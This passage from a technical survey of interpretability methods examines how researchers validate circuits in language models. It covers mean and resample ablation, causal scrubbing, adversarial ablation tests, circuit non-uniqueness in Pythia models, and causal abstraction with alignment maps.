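2. For each pair, swap the "high" and "low" labels with a probability of one half.
3. Repeat the whole selection on the relabelled data, with the same shortlists, limit on heads and stopping rule.
4. Score the heads it finds on evaluation prompts with labels swapped in the same way.
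5. Do this B times and count the number of runs, c, that score at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is (1 + c) / (B + 1), where B is the number of relabelled searches and c is the number that scored at least as high as the real search. The real search scored 2.69, and none of the 99 relabelled searches reached that, so p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 runs. The researchers could run this test only for the random order of symbols, because the test needs at least eight distinct pairs and the other orders always produce the same prompt for a given count.

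This null accounts for the freedom of the search, but the paper's scoring makes it easy to reject. The score can't be larger than the count effect in the data, and swapping labels at random nearly cancels that effect. For example, with 96 pairs that each differ by 3 logits, the average after swapping would typically be about 0.3 above or below zero, so no set of heads could score near 2.69. The result is good evidence that the count effect is real and that the chosen heads account for much of it, but weak evidence that no other set would have done as well. The paper itself says that rejecting the null doesn't prove the mechanism unique.

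### Circuits for other tasks as the control

Another well-matched baseline is a circuit that the same search found for a different task. Li and Subramani made this comparison in two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam called ARC.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit S consists of the units selected on at least half of the prompts. They measured accuracy on 200 other prompts and calculated three quantities:

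- reuse: the average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|, where C_i is the circuit for prompt i
- necessity: (accuracy with a random control ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / accuracy of the intact model
- specificity gap: the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Reuse measures how consistent the circuit is across prompts. Higher necessity is better here. The earlier score of the same name measured how much of the behaviour remained, so lower was better. If the intact model is always right, and its accuracy falls to 90% when the control is ablated and to 34% when the circuit is ablated, then necessity is 0.56.

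The researchers used two search methods, RelP and EAP-IG, which is based on integrated gradients. The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other measures, with the gap in percentage points.

| Units and search method | Reuse | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
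| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but not specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Their 4% reuse is still more than chance, because if the search had picked a random 10% of neurons on each prompt, practically none would have appeared on half of the prompts. Both patterns held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means instead of zero.

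The overlap between circuits helps explain the lack of specificity. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an index of 0.23, so the choice of search method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks perform general computation used in every task.

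The large number of MLP blocks in the circuits also weakens the necessity result for EAP-IG. The random control is supposed to draw as many units of each type from outside the circuit as the circuit contains. But in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for single prompts contain 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks on average. That leaves too few blocks outside the circuit for an equal control, so part of the 0.56 may reflect the importance of MLP blocks in general. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits selected by the same search.

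Individual tasks differed from the averages. The addition circuit was unusually specific to its task. Ablating only the components it didn't share with another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features as the units. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit made only of recurring units would leave out the ones that select the name.

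## Stricter tests than mean-ablation

In a mean-ablation test, the researcher simultaneously replaces the output of each node outside the circuit with a fixed value. A circuit can pass because it happens to work under that single condition. Stricter tests vary the replacement values or the set of ablated nodes.

### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Li and Janson write the replacement as

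ã = a(x′), with x′ independent of x

For example, on the IOI prompt about Mary and John, a head outside the circuit might output what it computed for a prompt about Anna and Tom.

The main argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a forum post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A researcher who says that a component doesn't matter usually means that its output contains no information about the current prompt that the behaviour needs. They rarely mean that later nodes ignore the output altogether, in which case replacing it with enormous numbers would change nothing. Resampling fits the usual claim because it keeps the component's normal range of outputs and breaks only the link to the current prompt.

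Resampling is usually harder to pass than mean-ablation because the nodes outside the circuit carry information about a different prompt. Suppose a model's logit difference is s + 3t, where s and t both equal +1 or −1 according to the right answer, and the proposed circuit contains only the node that computes s. Mean-ablating t leaves s, which has the right sign on every prompt. Resampling t gives s + 3s′, where s′ is the answer to another prompt. Half the time the two answers differ and the logit difference is −2s, which has the wrong sign.

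The average logit difference doesn't show this. The resampled output is 4s or −2s with equal probability, so it averages s, the same as under mean-ablation. A researcher has to measure accuracy or a loss to see the effect.

We can say more exactly when resampling is harder. As before, let g(c) be the average loss when a component always outputs c, and let μ be its mean. Mean-ablation gives a loss of g(μ), and resampling gives the average of g over the values the component takes. If g is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, Jensen's inequality gives

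g(μ) ≤ E[g(a(x′))]

and resampling can never do better than the mean. But g need not be convex. In the earlier absolute-value example, the loss is 0 at both values that h takes and 1 at their mean, so resampling leaves the output intact and mean-ablation breaks it. Neither test is therefore stricter on every network. Gao and colleagues describe using the mean as a strictly weaker requirement than accepting any value from the data. That fits their experience with sparse models, but it isn't true in general, because the mean may not be one of the values in the data.

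### What paired prompts leave in place

Many studies take x′ from a matched prompt instead of a random one. This removes only what differs between the two prompts, so anything they share stays in the nodes outside the circuit.

Gao and colleagues give an example from their variable-type task, in which the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type. If the name is "current", a node that carries the name has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. A circuit could omit the whole mechanism for copying the name and still score well. The model needs that mechanism for the task because the name changes from pair to pair. Mean-ablation over general code exposes the omission, since an average over many names contains no particular name.

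In their early experiments, paired patching gave good scores much more easily than mean-ablation did, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. Paired patching still suits narrower questions, such as which nodes carry the type once the model has found the variable.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating the complement tests which components matter, but not whether a researcher has correctly described what each component computes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out this limitation in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, another write-up of the Redwood work. Causal scrubbing addresses it by also resampling the nodes inside the circuit.

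The researcher first writes the hypothesis in three parts:

- G, a graph of the model's computation, including the loss
- I, a graph of simple steps that a person can understand, called the interpretation
- c, a map from each node of I to a node of G, which preserves the connections between them

The nodes of G that have no counterpart in I are the ones the researcher considers unimportant.

In an example from Redwood Research, the input is three numbers and a label that is true or false. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, node B represents whether the second is, and node D represents whether at least one of them is. Node C and the third number don't matter. The procedure works backwards from the output. With numbers filled in for illustration, one run might go as follows:

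1. Draw a reference input from the data, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true".
2. For D, draw an input on which the interpretation gives D the same value. (1, 9, 2) qualifies because 9 is above 3.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is above 3. It isn't, so (2, 7, 5) qualifies. For B, the second number has to be above 3, so (8, 4, 0) qualifies.
4. Give A the 2 from its own input, but take the other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B with its 4. Compute C entirely from a random input.
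5. Run D on the resulting activations and score the output against the reference label.

In this run, A should represent "false", although it would represent "true" on the reference input. The hypothesis permits the change because B still represents "true", and so does D. If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should affect the loss. A single run can combine many inputs, up to 51 for one of Redwood's own hypotheses. The procedure repeats this many times and averages the loss.

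Gao and colleagues reduce the method to two demands:

- If a researcher says that two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
- If a researcher says that a node is irrelevant, it should be able to take any value that it takes on the training data.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet either requirement. Resample ablation of the nodes outside the circuit tests only the requirement about irrelevant nodes, which in early results was already much harder to satisfy than mean-ablation.

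To test the requirement about equivalent values, they forced each node in a circuit to take one of two values, depending on whether its activation was above or below a threshold. If the task loss stays low, the differences between activations on the same side of the threshold don't matter. This often worked, but the results were noisy, and some nodes need more than two values. One node in the bracket-counting task distinguishes between positions outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Other nodes, mostly keys in attention heads, have activations that grow steadily through the text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. A label such as "active inside a list" would not fully describe either kind of node.

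### Scoring a scrubbed model

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* scores a hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after scrubbing. L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the inputs. Scrubbing would give this same loss under the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input. The score can be negative or above 100%.

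A scrubbed model can score a high percentage even when its output no longer depends on the input. Suppose two answers are equally common and a model gives the right one a probability of 99.9%, for a loss of 0.001. With shuffled labels it is wrong half the time, and its loss rises to about 3.45. A scrubbed model that gave both answers a probability of 50%, whatever the input, would have a loss of 0.69 and a score of 80%. According to the appendix, the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

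Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. One head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative, and the other two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information:

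| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, plus the inputs of the two counting heads | 88% |
| Three heads, plus the inputs of the depth head | 84% |
| Three heads, plus the inputs of all of them | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, on text where induction was likely to help. A simple version of that account recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding further pathways. Ablation had seemed to support the simple version well, so this is good evidence that causal scrubbing can find gaps in a description that ordinary ablation misses.

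It is less clear how low a score has to be before a description is useless. One author later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers. A reader of the original post worried that the method sets too high a bar for a circuit. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post that tests the method on artificial examples, replied that a hypothesis that fails the test can hardly be true, because if it were true, the replacements would be harmless.

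That reply is right about the hypothesis as stated, but a false hypothesis can still be close to the truth. Causal scrubbing permits a swap only when the interpretation gives exactly the same value on both inputs. If a node represents a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of open brackets, the test can't swap two inputs whose proportions are nearly but not exactly equal. Redwood Research lists this as an inconsistency, because researchers accept imperfect scores in practice but the swap rule allows no approximation.

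### Three objections to the mean, and the replies

Redwood Research made three objections to ablating with zero or the mean. Gao and colleagues replied to each.

One objection to mean-ablation is that a component may never output its mean, as with |h|. Training didn't determine how later nodes respond to such a value, so the ablated model may do better or worse than it should. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. If it does, they expect unusual activations to hurt performance much more often than they help, which would make the test too strict.

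A related objection is that mean-ablation affects the score unpredictably. The appendix gives the example of a model that estimates a number and gives larger answers when an irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. This ablation improves the score if the model's estimates on the chosen data are usually too low, and worsens it if they are usually too high. Gao and colleagues think that such effects mostly add variance and lower the score on average, and so are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

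Both replies are reasonable for a circuit that a researcher chose before running the test, but much weaker for one found by pruning. Suppose mean-ablation gives an undeserved improvement to only one candidate circuit in 1,000. A search that compares 100,000 candidates will include about 100 of these, and it selects for low loss. Each step of pruning by gradient descent also moves towards whatever lowers the loss, rather than sampling candidates at random. So exceptions that are rare among all circuits can be common among the circuits that pruning returns. Drori's nonsense circuit is an exception that pruning found, though with zero-ablation.

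Resampling during the search makes it less likely that a circuit is selected to suit a particular replacement value, because an improvement has to hold across many values instead of one. A check that takes less compute is to prune with the mean and then score the finished circuit with resampled values. The search never used those values, so the circuit can't have been selected to suit them.

The remaining objection is that mean-ablation removes variation that the model uses. In the appendix's example, a model normally uses components M1 and M2. Because it was trained with dropout, it can use M3 in place of M2 when M2's output is missing. If a researcher fixes M2 at its mean, which is zero here, M3 takes over and M2 appears irrelevant. If the researcher resamples M2 instead, its output looks normal, so M3 stays inactive, and performance falls because M2's output carries information about a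 different prompt.

Gao and colleagues reply that they also ran the necessity test, which reduces this problem without eliminating it. In the same example, suppose the researcher proposes a circuit of M1 and M3, and the model needs M1 whether it uses M2 or M3. With M2 mean-ablated, the circuit still works. With M1 and M3 ablated, the behaviour fails, because M2 can't produce it without M1. The circuit passes both tests even though the intact model uses M2 and not M3. The necessity test would have caught the error only if M2 could do the task alone. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

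### When the errors cancel

Testing all the outside nodes together can also hide their importance. Suppose a model's output is

s + p + q, with p = 3s and q = −3s

where s is +1 or −1 and carries the right answer. The proposed circuit contains only the node that computes s. Since p and q both have a mean of zero, mean-ablation gives:

| Ablated | Output | Squared error against the intact model |
|---|---|---|
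| Nothing | s | 0 |
| p and q | s | 0 |
| p only | −2s | 9 |
| q only | 4s | 9 |

The sufficiency test ablates p and q together, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But ablating p alone reverses the answer, so p can affect the answer even though it is outside the circuit.

In the intact model, p and q do cancel on these prompts, which is one defense of the circuit. But on other prompts they may not be equal and opposite, and the circuit would not show that the output will change. The name-movers and negative name-movers in GPT-2 small are a partial example. In a large graph, a pruning search can also go beyond pairs that already cancel and remove many important nodes whose ablations do damage in opposite directions, so that the total damage is small.

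Resampling detects the problem only if p and q take their values from different prompts. If both come from the same prompt, they still add up to zero and the circuit passes. If they come from separate prompts, the output is

s + 3s′ − 3s″

which equals s half the time, 7s a quarter of the time and −5s a quarter of the time. Causal scrubbing normally uses one random input for all the unimportant inputs to a node, so it would pass this circuit too. The appendix permits separate draws but doesn't make them the default. Its reasons are that the set of separate nodes depends on how the researcher draws the graph, and that the ablated activations should keep some of their usual correlations.

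Averaging can hide the errors again. The four outputs in the table average s, the same as the intact output, so a researcher who averaged the logit difference over all four conditions would miss them. Computing the squared error or the KL divergence for each run would reveal them.

Errors can cancel across prompts as well as across nodes. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1. The model computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. A false hypothesis leaves out the last number. After scrubbing, the error is 0 on a quarter of the runs, 4 on another quarter and 2 on the rest. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, especially when the model does the task badly.

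### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

A circuit whose outside nodes are truly irrelevant should keep working whichever of them the researcher ablates. If S is a set of nodes that contains the whole circuit C, the requirement is that

S(x) ≈ M(x) for every S with C ⊆ S ⊆ M

where S(x) is the output with everything outside S ablated. The ordinary sufficiency test checks only the case S = C. It is impossible to check them all: the 118 attention heads outside the IOI circuit have about 3 × 10^35 subsets.

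Parameter decomposition, a line of work on splitting up a network's weights, uses this requirement to decide which parts a network needs. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of two vectors, and looks for a sum in which any given input needs only a few of them. The others must be removable in any combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested this with randomly chosen ablations. The ablations can also be partial, which for an activation means using

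r · a(x) + (1 − r) · ã

with r between 0 and 1. In the cancellation example, the output becomes s(1 + 3r_p − 3r_q). If r_p and r_q are independent and uniformly distributed, the answer is wrong whenever r_q exceeds r_p by more than a third, which happens in 22% of runs. A few dozen random ablations would almost certainly expose the problem.

Random ablations are less useful when the damage depends on a rare combination. If a circuit fails only when ten particular nodes are in one arrangement of on and off, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the random choice with an adversary, a search for the ablations that do the most damage. They used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces of weight matrices. A researcher can apply the same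 test to a circuit of heads or neurons by letting the adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate.

Redwood Research had suggested something similar for causal scrubbing. An adversary makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most, and can add an important mechanism that the hypothesis omits, such as heads that suppress the answer.

An adversary that controls the outside nodes also makes some of the failures in Drori's replication harder to produce. It can ablate nothing, and the nonsense circuit would then fail the test because the intact model doesn't give the nonsense answers. It can also avoid ablating the nodes that keep the residual stream at its usual length, so a circuit can't rely on a small divisor in the final normalisation to enlarge a weak signal.

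However, an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit. Suppose the circuit contributes 2 in favour of the right answer on every prompt, and another 100 nodes each add +0.1 or −0.1 at random, regardless of the answer. Their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1 in either direction, so the intact model is nearly always right. If the adversary can choose a different subset for each prompt, it will ablate the roughly 50 nodes that add +0.1 on that prompt and keep those that add −0.1. The remaining nodes then subtract about 5, which brings the output to about −3, so the circuit fails because of noise.

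The solution is to make the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. A noisy node that opposes the right answer on one prompt favours it on another, so no single choice lowers the average output much. With 100 prompts, the adversary's best choice would lower it by only about 0.4, from 2 to 1.6. The circuit in the cancellation example still fails this test, because ablating p alone reverses the answer on every prompt. The batch has to be large enough for the noise to average out, since with very few prompts the adversary could again exploit chance patterns.

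## What passing these tests shows about causal structure

Suppose a behaviour survives when a researcher mean-ablates everything outside a circuit, but fails when the researcher mean-ablates the circuit itself. Both results are causal findings, because the researcher changed activations inside the network and measured the effect. Training a classifier to read the gender of a name from an activation would give weaker evidence, because the classifier can succeed even if the model never uses that information (Geiger, Ibeling et al., *Causal Abstraction*, 2023). Still, each ablation result supports a narrower claim than "this circuit performs the behaviour".

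### What each test establishes

Passing the sufficiency test supports the claim that, on these prompts and by this metric, the model still shows the behaviour when the activations outside the circuit are all replaced by their means at once.

The claim depends on the reference distribution and the chosen graph, and it covers only one combination of ablations.

If the behaviour fails in the necessity test, the intact model's behaviour on these prompts depends on at least one of the circuit's activations differing from its mean. The test doesn't show which activations matter, or how many. A circuit that passes both tests would still pass if a researcher added ten idle heads to it. The failure also doesn't prove that the circuit carried information about the prompt. In the earlier example where the next node computes |h|, the output fails because ablation sets h to its mean, a value it never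 normally takes.

Together, the tests can also rule out a second sufficient circuit that shares no components with the first, provided that ablating more components never restores a behaviour that has failed. Such a circuit would lie entirely in the complement. The behaviour has already failed with the whole complement running, so it would also fail with only part of it running. The assumption can be false, since ablating a component that suppresses the right answer may restore the behaviour. Even where it holds, the tests don't rule out another sufficient circuit that overlaps with the first.

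### What does not follow

Passing both tests doesn't show that a circuit is unique, because each test scores one subgraph without comparing it with others that might score equally well.

The circuit's nodes may also do something different in the intact model, as Drori found in pruned models. The necessity test can't detect this because it overwrites the nodes' activations.

Neither score depends on how the heads are labeled. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the names of the name-mover and S-inhibition heads, their circuit would still have recovered 87% of the logit difference. Evidence for a label has to come from other experiments, such as checking which words a head attends to, or changing its signal and predicting the new output.

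Both scores are averages over a sample of prompts. If the sample is random, they are evidence of how well the circuit matches the model on other prompts from the same templates. But the circuit may follow a rule that fails to match the model on other kinds of prompts. Drori's circuits for prompts about two people of different genders disagreed with the model when both people had the same gender.

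Passing a sufficiency test doesn't show that each node outside the circuit is irrelevant by itself. The effects of two such nodes may cancel, or a backup head inside the circuit may take over when a main head outside it is ablated. Because the test ablates all the outside nodes together, it supports a claim only about the whole group, and a claim about one node requires ablating that node alone.

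### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The best evidence on whether circuits are unique in language models comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which searched repeatedly for circuits on one sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were in the model's training data. The researchers used four frequency bands and a control that drew words in proportion to their frequency. They ran the search three times per condition on each of the five Pythia models, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

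Nearly all of these circuits are good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy on its own condition. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. Each circuit also did better than 100 random sets with the same number of edges. However, the random edges did not have to connect, so many of these sets may have had no working path through the model.

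Yet the circuits differed considerably. The table gives the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from separate runs on the same band, then for pairs from different bands. The last column shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remains when the researchers keep only the "universal core", the edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by the core |
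|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges the search selected. Repeating the search on new words of the same frequency changed the selected edges far more. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the edges found for a frequency band appeared in all three of its runs. But when the researchers tested the circuits on prompts from another run, accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its level on the circuits' own prompts, depending on the model.

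The circuits' shared core resembles a known mechanism in which previous-token heads and induction heads together copy a repeated sequence. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the core, as were induction heads in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern. The core alone was not enough, but the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. The researchers suggest that the search must select among interchangeable routes, and that small differences between prompts can determine which one it selects.

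They also ran a positive control to check that their method could detect two mechanisms where they existed. They trained small transformers on two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, direct ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

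The evidence for a single mechanism is still weaker than the evidence for many circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

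Adding one condition's "band-specific" edges to the core of Pythia-1.4B raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and 0.733 on the others. This result is hard to interpret because the added set probably included edges that other conditions had also selected, which would make it transfer well. The 0.756 gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing.

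In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The model may already have found the answer by the layer where this replacement works best, so the result shows that the model stores answers in the same form across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how the model finds them.

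The replacement value matters here too. The search used resample ablation. When the researchers switched to mean-ablation, the circuits' average accuracy on their own conditions ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across models, and in the three largest models the universal core barely worked on its own. A definition of the mechanism as "what the core does" would therefore depend on the type of ablation.

### How many explanations fit one small network

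The Pythia circuits may be different selections of parts from the same mechanism. It would be a more serious problem if the same evidence fit contradictory explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

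They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one as a separate network, without the other nodes and edges. This removes more than mean-ablation, which would leave the average activations of those other nodes in place. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all their data.

They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A label had to be consistent, meaning that the gate's output for the labelled inputs always matched the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

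| Inputs | Activation | Label if 0.5 or more counts as "on" | Label if 1.5 or more counts as "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one, and both labels match its activations perfectly. Choices like this multiply across neurons. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

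Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit still left more than one explanation that passed the test. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons in a network that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each candidate match by swapping activations between inputs and comparing the network's output with the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

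The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A language model is larger and trained on far more tasks, so these two trends don't predict how many interpretations would fit a language model.

There are also reasons to expect fewer perfect circuits under a typical ablation test. XOR has only four input combinations, here with added noise, and a circuit passed if it gave the right yes-or-no answers. Matching a language model's logit differences on thousands of varied prompts is much harder. The circuit search had no necessity test and covered every subgraph, so it could count two circuits as separate when they differed only by one idle edge. The labelling problem is harder to dismiss, because OR and AND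 are different accounts of the same neuron, and neither ablating the neuron nor keeping it can show which is right.

### Causal abstraction: matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. In Geiger and colleagues' version, a researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each step. The researcher then assigns each variable a group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some neurons may be left unassigned.

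The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i)

Here N_i is the network's state after intervention i, and τ translates that state into the algorithm's variables. The matching intervention on the algorithm is ω(i), and A_ω(i) is the algorithm's state after it. So intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

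For IOI, a two-step algorithm might record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then output the other name. On the prompt about Mary and John, where John gives the drink, the recorded value is "second" and the output is "Mary". Suppose a researcher replaces the activations thought to hold this value with those from a prompt where the first name is repeated. Changing the recorded value to "first" makes the algorithm output "John", so the network should output "John" too, even though that is the wrong answer to the prompt. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

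Mean-ablating the same activations would be a much weaker test than the interchange intervention, which checks for a particular new answer. Mean-ablation checks only whether the model loses its preference for "Mary". That would also happen if the activations held the name itself, or if later nodes only worked properly when the activations were in their normal range.

Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation test fits the same framework, but with a very simple algorithm of three variables: the input, the output and a switch that says whether the ablation is on. For a sufficiency test, the algorithm copies the network when the switch is off and keeps only the chosen behaviour when it is on. If a circuit passes, this algorithm is at least approximately a correct abstraction of the network. But the algorithm has no variable for "which name is repeated". Geiger and colleagues therefore conclude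 that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

They place causal scrubbing in the same category, even though it starts from a detailed hypothesis. Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose which inputs should be interchangeable. It never changes a variable in the algorithm to see whether the network's output changes to match. A hypothesis with unnecessary distinctions can therefore still pass, because those distinctions only rule out some harmless swaps.

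### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions have their own weakness, which is that researchers can choose where a variable is stored. A single neuron often takes part in several computations, so researchers usually look for a variable in a combination of neurons. They train an alignment map that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between prompts, and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes.

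Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
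- Every layer has activations that would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can do the computation itself. Since each layer preserves the whole input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the map can convert the change into whatever activations make the remaining layers give the required answer. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even if it never computed the variable.

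Sutter and colleagues then showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They tested the two-step IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

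Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify choosing linear maps, even though this looks like an argument for them. Some features may not be stored linearly, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory. They treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

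One such experiment is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. Pruning has a similar problem, except that there the freedom to fit the data comes from the choice of nodes instead of the map.

Ordinary mean-ablation works on the network's own heads or neurons and doesn't train a map, so the theorem doesn't undermine it. But if a variable is spread over many of these units, it may be impossible to remove without damaging other computations. The theorem's objection applies when a researcher goes beyond saying that certain heads matter and claims that they store a particular variable, if the evidence for that claim comes from a trained map.

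### Locating a behaviour and explaining it

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how much of this matters. Méloux and colleagues describe, without fully adopting, a pragmatic view that an explanation needs to be useful for prediction or control, and that several explanations can be. Their example is a dispute over interchange interventions on trained subspaces. Makelov and colleagues objected that such an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour.

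Ablation scores may well be enough for someone who only wants to locate a behaviour. If the aim is to disable the behaviour by fixing certain activations, the necessity test already does exactly that, and the remaining question is what else the change would damage. It doesn't matter that another search would have returned different edges. If a stable list is useful, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

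The stricter view is that an explanation must specify what the network computes and survive interventions that could prove it wrong. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings. They also point out that a researcher can steer a model's output without understanding the model, by inserting activations that no input would produce. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is correct either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different account because it needs one more node.

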